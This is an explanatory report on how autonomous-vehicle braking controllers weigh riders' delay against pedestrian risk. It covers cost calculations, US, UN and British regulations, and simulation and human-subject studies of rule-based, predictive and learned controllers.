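Five seconds of one rider's time is then worth 5 × $21.80 ÷ 3,600, or 3 cents. If braking would certainly prevent the death (*s* = 1), the break-even chance of a death is

$0.0303 ÷ $13,700,000 = 2.2 in a billion

or about 1 in 450 million. The table shows how this changes when braking costs more.

| What braking costs | Value | Break-even chance of a death |
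|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds for one rider | 3.0 cents | 2.2 in a billion |
| 5 seconds for an average car | 4.6 cents | 3.4 in a billion |
| 5 seconds for an average car and ten more behind it | 51 cents | 37 in a billion |
| 5 seconds for one rider, plus a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $50,000 rear-end collision | 53 cents | 39 in a billion |

The threshold is low, but so is the average risk, which makes braking for everyone the car passes hard to justify. American drivers killed 7,314 pedestrians in 2023 over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one death per 440 million miles. If a car lost an extra five seconds in every mile, the delay would be worthwhile only if it prevented nearly every pedestrian death. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for the delay, and so would looking only at city streets, since the national figure includes motorways with no pedestrians. Still, if a car passes ten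 people at the kerb in each mile (an invented figure), the average person's risk is about a tenth of what would justify a five-second delay. The delay is worthwhile for people whose risk is well above average, so the controller needs some way of identifying them.

The break-even chance is higher for a collision than for a death, because most pedestrians survive being hit at 30 km/h. The department values a serious injury at about a tenth of a life, or $1.4 million. A collision at 30 km/h has a 32% chance of causing a serious injury, so it costs at least $460,000. Delaying one rider by five seconds therefore breaks even if it reduces the chance of a collision by about 1 in 15 million.

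Nobody can measure risks this small for a single encounter. By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, confirming a death rate below 2.2 in a billion would take about 1.4 billion encounters without a death. A predictor that gives a person a 2% chance of crossing may be reasonably accurate, but the chance that this person dies is the product of several such estimates, some of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. Designers therefore use the threshold mainly to compare policies over many encounters, while the controller works with distances, time gaps and crossing probabilities.

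The pedestrian's time counts as well. Federal guidance doubles the value of time people spend waiting, according to a comparison of state and federal values by California's transport department (Caltrans, 2026). If the doubling applies at a kerb, the 6.6 seconds the pedestrian in the worked crossing would wait for a car to pass are worth 8 cents. A full stop delays each rider by 4.2 seconds, worth 2.5 cents. Counting only time, giving way costs less than making the pedestrian wait, unless the cars that have to stop carry about four or more people in total.

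### Hard braking has victims too

The last row of the table uses invented figures to illustrate the calculation. The cost of a hard stop is the cost of the delay plus *q* × *H*, where *q* is the chance that the stop injures a rider or someone in the car behind and *H* is the cost of the injury. If *q* is 1 in 100,000 and *H* is $50,000, the expected injury cost is 50 cents per stop, compared with 3 cents for the delay. If *q* were one in a million, the expected injury cost would be 5 cents, still more than the delay.

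The main argument against unnecessary hard braking is safety, and delay is a small part of it. A gentle early slowdown loses half a second and puts almost nobody at risk, so it needs much weaker evidence than an emergency stop. Hard braking is clearly justified once a person is in the car's path. If they have a one-in-ten chance of being hit at 30 km/h, the expected harm is about $46,000, far more than any plausible estimate of the expected harm from a rear-end collision.

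A fleet operator can make *q* smaller without changing the threshold by having the controller brake harder when nobody is following closely and start braking earlier when somebody is.

### Three ways to state the objective

A weighted sum is one of three common ways to write the trade-off into a controller. The controller picks the action with the lowest total of *w*₁ × risk + *w*₂ × delay + *w*₃ × discomfort, so the ratio *w*₁ ÷ *w*₂ sets how many seconds of delay it accepts to reduce risk by one unit. Jayaraman and colleagues' controller works this way. Shifting its weights from speed to safety added about 2.3 seconds per run and prevented collisions in 1% of runs, which comes to 229 seconds, or $1.40 of one rider's time, per collision avoided. At the department's values, the benefit of the safest setting exceeds its cost by a factor of several hundred thousand. The factor is this large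 because the car hit one simulated pedestrian in a hundred when its controller was weighted only for speed, far more than would be hit on any real street. On a real street, the same 2.3 seconds would reduce risk much less.

Minimizing a weighted sum of delay and collisions can miss sensible settings. Suppose three settings add 1, 2 and 3 seconds of delay and cause 10, 6 and 0 collisions per million encounters. None of them beats another on both counts, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. But no pair of weights selects the 2-second setting, because it beats the fastest one only if a second of delay counts as less than 4 collisions per million encounters, and the slowest one only if a second counts as more than 6.

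The second form is a hard safety constraint. The designer sets a rule, such as never passing with a PET under 1.5 seconds, and the controller minimises delay among the actions that satisfy it. With a limit of 6 collisions, this could select the 2-second setting. A constraint is easier for an outsider to check, and it doesn't let riders' time savings outweigh a pedestrian's safety margin.

It still implies a price. Let *D*(*r*) be the smallest average delay a controller can achieve while keeping the chance of a collision at or below *r*. Tightening the limit from *r* to a smaller *r′* raises the delay, and the price of each collision avoided is

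[*D*(*r′*) − *D*(*r*)] ÷ (*r* − *r′*)

Economists call the extra delay per collision avoided the shadow price of a risk limit. Suppose halving the risk from one in a million to one in two million would raise the average delay from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. The shadow price is then 0.2 ÷ 0.0000005 = 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours, per collision avoided. For one rider, that delay is worth about $2,400. A designer who keeps the limit at one in a million is therefore declining to spend $2,400 to avoid a collision, although the department's values put the cost of even a 30 km/h collision at over $460,000. The same calculation works for a limit on distance or PET, given an estimate of how the risk changes with that limit.

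The delay that the constraint implicitly accepts for a given reduction in risk also varies between encounters. Meeting the 1.5-second rule may add a tenth of a second of delay on an empty street, and four seconds with ten cars behind. The same total delay would prevent more harm if the controller allocated it where each second reduces risk the most, as a weighted sum does. A constraint also cannot always be met. When a child runs out 5 m ahead of a car at 30 km/h, no action satisfies the rule, and the controller needs another objective. The usual remedy is to allow violations at a very large penalty, which turns the constraint back into a weighted sum with a large weight on violations.

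The third form, a cap on collision probability, keeps the chance of a collision below a small limit and minimises delay within that limit. This lets the controller pass a person who will almost certainly wait, which a constraint against every step the person could conceivably take would forbid. But a cap has two weaknesses that the other forms avoid. Like a plain count of collisions, it ignores how hard the impact is. It also does not reward reducing risk any further below the limit, so the controller will raise the risk to the limit to save a tenth of a second, even when the vehicle is empty.

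A cap on collision probability means little unless the designer specifies what it covers, such as a single decision or a whole encounter. A controller that decides ten times a second and allows a one-in-a-million chance of collision at each decision could accumulate a risk of up to 30 in a million over three seconds. Even with a cap of one in a million per encounter, a fleet with ten million encounters a day could average ten collisions a day and still comply. The cap also applies to estimated probabilities, so if the predictor underestimates the danger tenfold, the true risk can be ten times the limit while the logged estimates stay within it.

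### Should anyone price lives against minutes?

Many people object to the whole exercise, partly because it adds up small benefits. At the department's values, 450 million delays of five seconds outweigh one death, although hardly any of the riders would notice their delay. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in severe pain at a television station during a World Cup match. Colleagues can free the technician at once only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon argues that they should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as the technician's. A pedestrian could make a similar argument about the riders' delays.

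Another complaint is that the value of a statistical life comes mostly from studies of workers, who accept more danger to themselves in exchange for higher pay. When a car passes a crossing at speed, however, the riders save time while pedestrians bear the risk, without having agreed to it or received anything in return.

The usual reply is that every choice of speed already trades delay against risk, even if the designer never states how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 20 km/h saves a minute per kilometre, and it raises the chance of serious injury in an impact from 17% to 32% by the formula above. Councils accept such risks when they set speed limits, and so does anyone who drives. Road agencies make the trade explicitly. In one worked example, the U.S. Department of Transportation values ending a two-minute wait for 1,000 cars a day at $403,155 a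 year and ending 0.7 deaths a year at $9.59 million, then adds the two. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* cites the fact that safety rules sometimes slow travel as one reason for valuing time.

The reply counters the idea that a designer can avoid the trade, but it doesn't show that $13.7 million is the right figure. People often choose speeds without thinking about the risk, and a common habit can be a bad one. The trade is also easier to defend than the one in Scanlon's case, where the technician is a known person in certain pain. A moving car spreads a tiny risk over everyone on the street, many of whom also ride in cars and gain from quick journeys, though children and people who can't afford the ride are less likely to benefit. A designer who takes the second complaint seriously could value the risk to outsiders at, say,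 ten times the official figure, which would lower the break-even chance of a death from 2.2 in a billion to 0.22. Since estimates of the risk may be off by more than a factor of ten, better evidence about risk would often change the controller more than a better dollar value would.

The department uses these official values for its own rules and the projects it funds, but they don't bind companies that build AVs. Traffic law, vehicle standards and the conditions for operating on public roads do limit a company's choice, though most of these cover collisions more than delay.

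### Stop or yield

In the United States, each state sets its own rules on pedestrian crossings, and the differences affect delay. California drivers must yield to a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk or in an unmarked one at an intersection, but slowing to let the person clear the lane is enough. Washington State drivers must stop and remain stopped while the pedestrian is on the car's half of the road or within one lane of it. Minnesota drivers must stop and wait until the pedestrian has passed their lane. For the 30 km/h car in the worked crossing, slowing to 20 km/h adds half a second, and a full stop adds 4.2 seconds. States that require a stop have in effect chosen a larger safety margin and accepted eight times the delay.

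Most of these duties begin when the pedestrian enters the road. Someone waiting on the kerb usually has no legal right to make a vehicle stop, so the law offers little guidance in the second and a half when the controller has to decide whether to slow for a person who has not moved. In Oregon, a pedestrian who intends to proceed is legally crossing as soon as any part of the body, or a cane or wheelchair, moves onto the road. German drivers must let people cross at a zebra crossing once they visibly want to use it, so judging intention is part of the legal duty. In Britain, drivers must give way to someone already on a zebra crossing, but the Highway Code only advises them to give way to someone waiting.

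In California, pedestrians also have duties. They may not suddenly leave the kerb into the path of a car close enough to be an immediate hazard, and outside crosswalks they must generally yield to cars. The driver still owes them due care in both cases, so a controller cannot assume that someone crossing in the wrong place has lost legal protection.

Some traffic laws penalise unnecessary stops. California, for example, forbids drivers to stop on a highway in a way that blocks the normal movement of traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send an AV's manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when the vehicle breaks a traffic rule. A stop for a person who looked likely to step out would probably count as necessary for safety, so the rule is more likely to apply to a car that stays stopped than to one that brakes too readily.

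### The US braking standard

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). It requires automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, in almost all new cars and light trucks, most of which have human drivers. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the system must work at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians and up to 90 mph for other vehicles. NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year.

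In the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy walks across from the right or runs across from the left, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, and an adult dummy stands or walks in the car's lane. The car travels at up to 60 km/h in most scenarios with an adult crossing and up to 50 km/h in the one with the hidden child. Some tests take place in darkness. To pass, the car must not touch the dummy. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the original hidden-child test that November.

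FMVSS 127 also penalises unnecessary braking, but only in two tests, both at 80 km/h. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one, and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add more than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. This is about 2.5 m/s², the usual threshold for hard braking, so a gentle slowdown passes. Neither test includes a person, so a system could brake hard for every pedestrian waiting at the kerb and still meet the standard, although it would fail if it braked too late for a single dummy.

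The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in 2024 and challenged it in court in January 2025. Its president predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and do little for safety. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, and Harris and colleagues report that it was still on hold in April 2026.

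On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group also found it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of AVs, which rely on automatic braking.

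Poor results in the dark are a reason to give engineers more time, but they also show that pedestrians lack protection at night, when they need it most. The proposal may matter more because NHTSA used it to request data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. Anyone replacing the invented *q* and *H* above with real figures would need that data.

### United Nations rules

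Many countries outside the United States share vehicle rules through the United Nations, and a type of car that one country approves can be sold in the others that apply the same rule. UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking for cars and vans, and includes tests with a pedestrian target that crosses the road. Manufacturers must also design the system to avoid braking when no collision is imminent, and demonstrate this to the approval authority. This requirement is broader than the two American tests, but it leaves more to the authority's judgement. In the European Union, every new car has needed automatic braking for pedestrians since July 2026.

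Emergency braking is a last resort, and an AV makes most of its choices long before it. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first UN rules to cover automated driving in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the requirements in two legal forms. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States may write into their own law. NHTSA had asked for public comment on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The second form is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

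The central requirement of the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems is that a system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The regulation has no list of braking tests with fixed pass marks. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a written safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, according to meeting reports from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks UN vehicle rules (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

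Much then depends on how a manufacturer interprets "careful driver". Under guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. They could compare the car with a model of a driver or judge its behaviour directly. The comparison could miss both avoidable collisions and needless stops. Suppose the model driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, that driver stops in 17 m and so avoids hitting anyone who steps out farther away than that. An AV that reacts in half a second stops in 8.5 m, so it could match the model while hitting people it had time to avoid. The comparison also wouldn't detect the needless stops of a car that stops for everyone on the kerb, since the model driver never hits those people either. Judging behaviour directly would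 reveal needless stops, but someone would have to decide how often a careful driver stops.

The UN regulation comes closest to penalising unnecessary braking in paragraph 6.1.2.3, which concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal of April 2026 to clarify the paragraph. Slowing for a traffic light or waiting at a turn would be acceptable, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. Stopping for a person who might step out would presumably be acceptable too. "Unreasonable" has no numerical threshold, so an authority could object to a car that stopped at every crossing but would struggle to say how many stops are too many. Countries were still revising the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

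### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has put a similar test into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which officials must take into account when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with AVs than without them. In 2025 the government called for evidence on what the principles should contain and set the second half of 2027 as its target for having the full system in place.

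A car that never hit a pedestrian but regularly caused rear-end collisions by braking unnecessarily could fail the requirement for safer roads overall. Neither of the two aims covers delay alone, so a slow but harmless car would satisfy both. It might still fall short of the ordinary standard for drivers, because British prosecutors treat needlessly slow driving and braking without good cause as examples of driving without reasonable consideration for others. The principles could settle whether an approving official would hold an AV to that standard.

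## How do controllers decide when to brake, and does predicting the pedestrian help?

Traffic law and the official values of time and life don't specify exactly when a car should brake, so the controller's designer has to choose. Some controllers react only to where the pedestrian is now, while others forecast where the pedestrian will be several seconds later. A good forecast gives the car more distance in which to stop. If someone steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car has to brake at 4.2 m/s² after a half-second reaction to stop before reaching them. If the controller had recognised the pedestrian's intention one second earlier, the car would have been 44 m away and 2.6 m/s² would have been enough. A wrong forecast leads to late or unnecessary braking.

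### Braking at a set distance

The simplest controller brakes whenever someone is on or near the road and the car is closer than a set distance. No single distance suits every speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With a trigger of 20 m and a half-second reaction, a car at 15 km/h starts braking 20 m away, although it could stop gently within 6.4 m. A car at 50 km/h has to brake at 7.4 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to an emergency stop.

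Yang, Redmill and Özgüner (2020), in *A Multi-State Social Force Based Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, simulated a rule that fixes the margin instead of the trigger. The car aims to stop 3 m short of the person, so at a distance *d* and speed *v* it brakes at

deceleration = *v*² ÷ 2(*d* − 3)

At 30 km/h this gives 1.6 m/s² from 25 m, 2.9 m/s² from 15 m and 5.0 m/s² from 10 m. The rule applies as soon as the person would enter the car's lane by continuing in a straight line at their present speed. It therefore brakes for someone walking up to the kerb to wait there, but not for someone standing at the kerb.

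Yang and colleagues simulated the rule 200 times for each of 30 combinations of starting distance and speed, up to 36 km/h. They did the same for a car that never reacted to pedestrians and for a predictive controller of the kind described below. When the pedestrian crossed first, the rule kept more distance than the predictive controller but braked more roughly. It lost less time than the predictive controller at higher speeds and more at lower ones. The simulated pedestrians may have been unrealistic, though. Yang and colleagues report a mean minimum acceptable gap of 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, which would make about a quarter of the pedestrians step out in front of any car. Kapania and colleagues, who took their figures from the same field study, used a mean of 4 seconds and a variance of 2.5, so Yang and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers, either in the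 paper alone or in the simulations too.

### Four modes

Kapania and colleagues' 2019 controller also follows fixed rules, but it switches between four modes based on distance and speed. It drives at the speed limit until the pedestrian starts moving towards the crosswalk, and it responds to that movement even if the pedestrian is still on the pavement. It then compares how long the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path with how long the car needs to reach its stopping point, 5 m before the crosswalk. If the car would arrive more than 4 seconds earlier, it keeps driving. For example, a pedestrian who sets out from the far side of a wide road, 10 m from the car's path, needs 8.3 seconds at 1.2 m/s. A car 25 m from its stopping point at 30 km/h needs 3 seconds, so it is 5.3 seconds ahead and drives through.

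If the car has less of a lead, the distance *d* to the stopping point determines the mode.

| Distance to the stopping point | At 30 km/h | Mode | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than *v*² ÷ (2 × 2) | Over 17.4 m | Yield | Holds its speed, then brakes at 2 m/s² |
| Between the two limits | 3.9 to 17.4 m | Brake hard | Brakes at *v*² ÷ 2*d* |
| Less than *v*² ÷ (2 × 9) | Under 3.9 m | Speed up | Accelerates at 2 m/s² |

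In yield mode, the car delays braking until the last point from which it can stop gently, allowing for brake lag. A pedestrian who set out early may have nearly crossed by then. The car returns to normal driving once the pedestrian has cleared the relevant part of the crosswalk, which designers can set to match each state's law.

Kapania and colleagues simulated 1,500 crossings of a four-lane road, 750 with this controller and 750 with a planner by Stanford engineer Sarah Thornton. Most of the delay came when pedestrians accepted gaps of 2 to 6 seconds. With shorter gaps the car was too close to stop and drove through, and with longer ones the pedestrian let it pass. Peak braking stayed at 2 m/s² in the vast majority of runs. The most dangerous cases came when someone stepped out beside the car's lane with a gap of 1.25 to 1.75 seconds. The car then sped up and passed with at least 2 m to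 spare.

Speeding up is the most questionable of the four modes. It starts when the car can no longer stop at its preferred point, 5 m before the crosswalk, even though it may still be able to stop short of the person. In one of the six trials with a real car and a virtual pedestrian, the pedestrian stepped out with a time gap of 1 second and the car accelerated. It was 7 m from the crosswalk, travelling at 7 m/s. An emergency stop at 9 m/s² after a half-second delay takes 6.2 m, so it could just have stopped. Accelerating gets a 5 m car clear of the crosswalk only about 0.3 seconds sooner than holding its speed. If the car still hit the person, it would do so at 32 km/h instead of 25 km/h, which raises the chance of serious injury from 24% to 35% by the formula in Ramesh and colleagues' work. The paper justifies accelerating on the grounds that a car that brakes so late may be hit from behind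 or block the crosswalk.

The other trials went much as designed. With a gap of 4 seconds the car stopped gently at its planned point, and with a gap of 7 seconds it only slowed a little. These trials show that the modes work with real brakes, but six trials are too few to draw much of a conclusion about safety.

### Planning with a probability

The four-mode controller treats the pedestrian as either moving or not, while Thornton's planner uses the probability that someone is crossing. The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a type of model for choosing actions when part of the situation can't be observed directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for the hidden part, and updates it with each observation.

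Suppose, to invent an example, that 2% of people in a certain position step out. A lean towards the road comes before 60% of crossings but also occurs in 3% of the people who go on waiting. Seeing a lean then raises the belief from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 29%

The planner picks the action with the highest expected reward under that belief, counting the steps that follow.

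Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, built an early version for a road on the Stanford campus where a large parked vehicle hides the crosswalk. The model tracks the car's speed in steps of 1 m/s, its position in steps of half a metre, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. The planner chooses what percentage of the desired speed to drive at. It earns 100 points for reaching the end of the road, loses 50 for failing to yield, and loses 5 for going faster than 6 m/s when it can't see anyone crossing. Thornton solved the problem in advance with a common shortcut that assumes all uncertainty disappears after the next step, so the planner never slows down just to get a better look.

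In the first results, with a person hidden behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and crept so close to the vehicle that it could no longer steer around it. Under a simpler rule, which lowered the speed according to how much of the road was hidden, the car got past but narrowly missed the person. Thornton concluded that the model of what the sensors would report needed work. In that model, a report of a pedestrian was only moderately more likely when someone was there than when nobody was, so each report only modestly changed the estimated probability of a pedestrian. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues later ran a planner of this type on a real car on a closed course (*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*).

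The version that Kapania and colleagues used for comparison, from Thornton's dissertation *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, also tracks the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped) and the car's previous acceleration. The planner braked more smoothly than the four-mode controller when pedestrians accepted gaps of 5 or 6 seconds, because it could start early and slow at less than 2 m/s². But it also slowed when the car could have driven through and when pedestrians were only waiting. Its model recorded whether the pedestrian was in the crosswalk but not where, so it treated a person stepping out next to the car the same as one setting out from the far side.

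This comparison was not entirely fair to the planner. Kapania and colleagues fixed the pedestrian's posture at "stopped", which removed the clue most likely to distinguish someone about to step out from someone waiting. The simulated car's low speed also favoured waiting for the first footstep. The result is good evidence for waiting on a slow street, but it does little to rule out planning with probabilities at higher speeds.

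Later planners include more in the belief. *Social-aware autonomous vehicle-pedestrian coupled decision-making and behavior planning* (Dang, 2026) combines a POMDP with game theory, so that the car and the pedestrian each choose a move by reasoning about the other's. The car's belief covers how rational the pedestrian is, and it changes as the pedestrian moves. In simulation, the planner matched the main patterns of people driving in virtual reality and gave a smoother ride. In Dang's experiments, the car's distance and acceleration influenced pedestrians' decisions most, so a forecast of the pedestrian has to include the car's own braking.

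### Re-planning several times a second

Model predictive control (MPC) computes the best series of accelerations for the next few seconds, applies the first, and then repeats the process with new measurements. It can therefore find partial slowdowns, which delay the car much less than a full stop.

Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks*, planned 5 seconds ahead and minimised the sum of four costs:

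cost = *w*₁ × (distance left to the destination)² + *w*₂ × (changes in acceleration)² + *w*₃ × (acceleration)² + *w*₄ × (speed − speed limit)²

The last three terms add up over all the steps of the plan. Safety is a hard constraint rather than one of the terms. The controller draws rectangles around the predicted positions of the car and the pedestrian, enlarges both to allow for uncertainty, and rejects any plan in which they overlap. A model trained on people crossing in front of AVs in virtual reality predicts the pedestrian's position. It estimates whether a person will accept a gap based on the gap itself, their waiting time, their distance from the kerb and from the crosswalk, and their walking speed. Solving the whole problem took about 25 milliseconds.

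The baseline was a rule-based controller that reacts when someone starts walking into the road and then always tries to stop. Each controller met 500 simulated pedestrians, of whom just over 400 crossed, on a road with a speed limit of 58 km/h. The predictive controller had no collisions and the rule-based one had four. That difference could be luck, since if the two were equally dangerous, the same controller would have all four collisions one time in eight. The difference in distance is more convincing. The predictive controller's closest approach averaged 33.7 m, compared with 20.1 m for the rule-based one.

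The predictive controller reached a fixed point beyond the crosswalk faster than the rule did, in 9.47 seconds against 11.14. Its measured interaction time was longer, at 6.08 seconds against 4.05, but travel time is a fairer measure because the interaction timing started at different moments. For the rule, it started when the pedestrian began to walk. For the predictive controller, it started when the controller predicted that they would, so earlier recognition lengthened the measured time.

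On a real street, this advantage would depend on what share of the people approaching the crosswalk actually cross. The controller assumes that they all want to, and in the simulation about 80% did. For those who didn't, it was slower than the rule, at 8.74 seconds against 8.27. If the published averages count every pedestrian equally, the predictive controller saved about 2.2 seconds for each person who crossed and lost about 0.5 for each who didn't. It would therefore save time overall only where more than about 18% cross. On a street where 2% do, it would lose about 0.4 seconds per person.

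Some of the time saved may not come from prediction. Under the rule, the car stopped for everyone who began to cross, however far away it was. In one run, the predictive controller slowed the car for a pedestrian who had accepted a gap of 3.6 seconds, then accelerated again before the pedestrian had left the car's lane. A rule could also be written to slow the car only as much as necessary.

A forecast can also cause the behavior it predicts. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, a car using MPC started 16.5 m from the crossing at 10 m/s, a time gap of 1.65 seconds. The pedestrian was walking up to the road and would accept only gaps over 4.27 seconds, so they slowed down to wait. But a straight-line forecast predicted that they would enter the car's lane, so the car braked. Braking lengthened the gap, and after about 2.2 seconds it was long enough for the pedestrian to cross. The car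 stopped for them. Yang and colleagues present this as a successful interaction. It was safe, but if the car had held its speed, it would have passed in about two seconds and the pedestrian could have crossed behind it.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller over many simulated runs, using rewards and penalties set by the designer. Training produces a policy, which determines how hard the car brakes from its sensor readings. The review *Graph Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Technology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early braking system of this kind that had no collisions when the time-to-collision was above 1.5 seconds. Braking fully at once would have done about as well, because even at 50 km/h an emergency stop takes only 19 m, the distance the car would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. The simulation also contained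 only one car and one person.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making of autonomous vehicles in interactions with jaywalkers*, added a module that predicts how severe a conflict is likely to become. They trained the controller on simulated jaywalkers whose movements they matched to survey data, and tested it with three levels of jaywalker traffic. It had the best safety results of the policies they compared, with a "low TTC ratio" of about 0.08, and its lead grew as jaywalker traffic became heavier. Its delay was the second lowest, at 8.1 seconds with medium jaywalker traffic and 8.5 seconds with heavy traffic. At least one other policy was faster but less safe, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from prediction and how much from caution.

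Learned controllers can do badly with people whose behaviour they can't anticipate. Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a car alongside 12 simulated pedestrians for the equivalent of about two years of driving. The car could not observe each pedestrian's tendency to jaywalk. In 500 test runs, it reached its goal 78% of the time and hit someone 14% of the time. Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalking crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as a legal one. Within 3 m of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.1 m/s, almost its top speed, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on a crosswalk.

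The best rule-based controller in the study reached its goal in 35% of runs and collided in 33%, but it was a very weak baseline because it drove at full throttle towards the goal. Adding braking didn't help because the controller couldn't steer around people. Part of the improvement came from the pedestrians. Aryan and colleagues took a car trained on its own and, without changing it, replaced pedestrians who always walked with ones who had learned to wait. The car's collision rate fell from 20% to 16%. A later section covers how training against simulated people shapes a controller.

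Adding traffic rules to the rewards seems to help by building in caution, without better prediction of the pedestrian. In *Traffic Rule-Embedded Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Fu, Wang and colleagues found that an agent trained with such rules had 0 collisions, compared with 7 for an agent trained only to avoid collisions. When they removed the rules one at a time, they found that yielding was essential for preventing the most dangerous failures.

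Rewards can also make a controller drive faster than a human would. In *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments* (2025), a learned controller drove among many pedestrians more smoothly than a recorded human driver, with an average jerk of 0.52 m/s³ against 0.61. Nine seconds into one scene, the human had slowed to 0.3 m/s, while the controller was driving at 5.5 m/s. The paper attributes this speed to rewards that encourage driving fast whenever no collision is imminent. The controller's collision rate was 0.06, the lowest among the automated controllers tested but far too high for any street.

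### What happened with real people

The pedestrians in all these tests were simulated. Varga, Brand and colleagues tested three controllers with real people in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2025, revised 2026). The paper lists 24 participants in one place and 25 in another. They stood in a dark 8 by 4 m room, facing a projected street, and wore a tracker at the waist so that the view changed as they walked. Each used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross, from 0 to 1.

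The cautious controller ignored the joystick. It stopped for anyone near the road if the time-to-collision was short, waited a fixed time, and then moved off slowly. The rule-based controller used the joystick signal in simple rules, such as yielding when it exceeded 0.5. The predictive controller was a form of MPC that forecast how fast the person would walk from *T*, the number of seconds by which they would reach the conflict point before the car:

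predicted walking speed = normal walking speed ÷ (1 + e^(*c* − *T*))

The setting *c* is higher for more cautious pedestrians. With *c* = 3, a lead of 5 seconds gives 88% of normal walking speed and a lead of 1 second gives 12%. The controller then minimised penalties for accelerating, straying from the desired speed and being close to the person, while keeping a minimum distance. Until the person was in the crossing area, it multiplied both the safety weight and the minimum distance by the joystick signal, so a signal of 0.5 halved them.

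This creates a problem when someone signals that they want to cross and then stands still. The car waits for the person, the person waits for the car, and neither moves. Varga and colleagues end the standoff by discounting the intention over time:

intention after *t* seconds = initial intention × 0.9^(*K* × *t*)

With *K* = 1 the intention halves every 6.6 seconds, and with *K* = 2 every 3.3 seconds. As it falls, the controller lets the car come closer and eventually drive on. In the formula, hesitation counts as a sign that the person won't cross, although some field studies suggest that long waits make people bolder. The danger is limited when the car is moving off from a standstill, since at 10 km/h it can make an emergency stop in about 2 m. The danger is greater if the car is still approaching at speed while the intention falls.

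The table gives average measurements from two tasks. In both, participants started towards the road and then hesitated at the edge, without following a fixed script. In one task they let the car go first, and in the other they eventually crossed in front of it.

| Measure | Cautious | Rule-based, uses intention | Predictive, uses intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, person hangs back | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
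| Completion time, person crosses late | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Deceleration needed, person hangs back | 1.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| Deceleration needed, person crosses late | 2.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Time-to-collision, person hangs back | 41.3 s | 7.9 s | 7.6 s |
| Time-to-collision, person crosses late | 42.1 s | 7.7 s | 7.9 s |
| Rating out of 15 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
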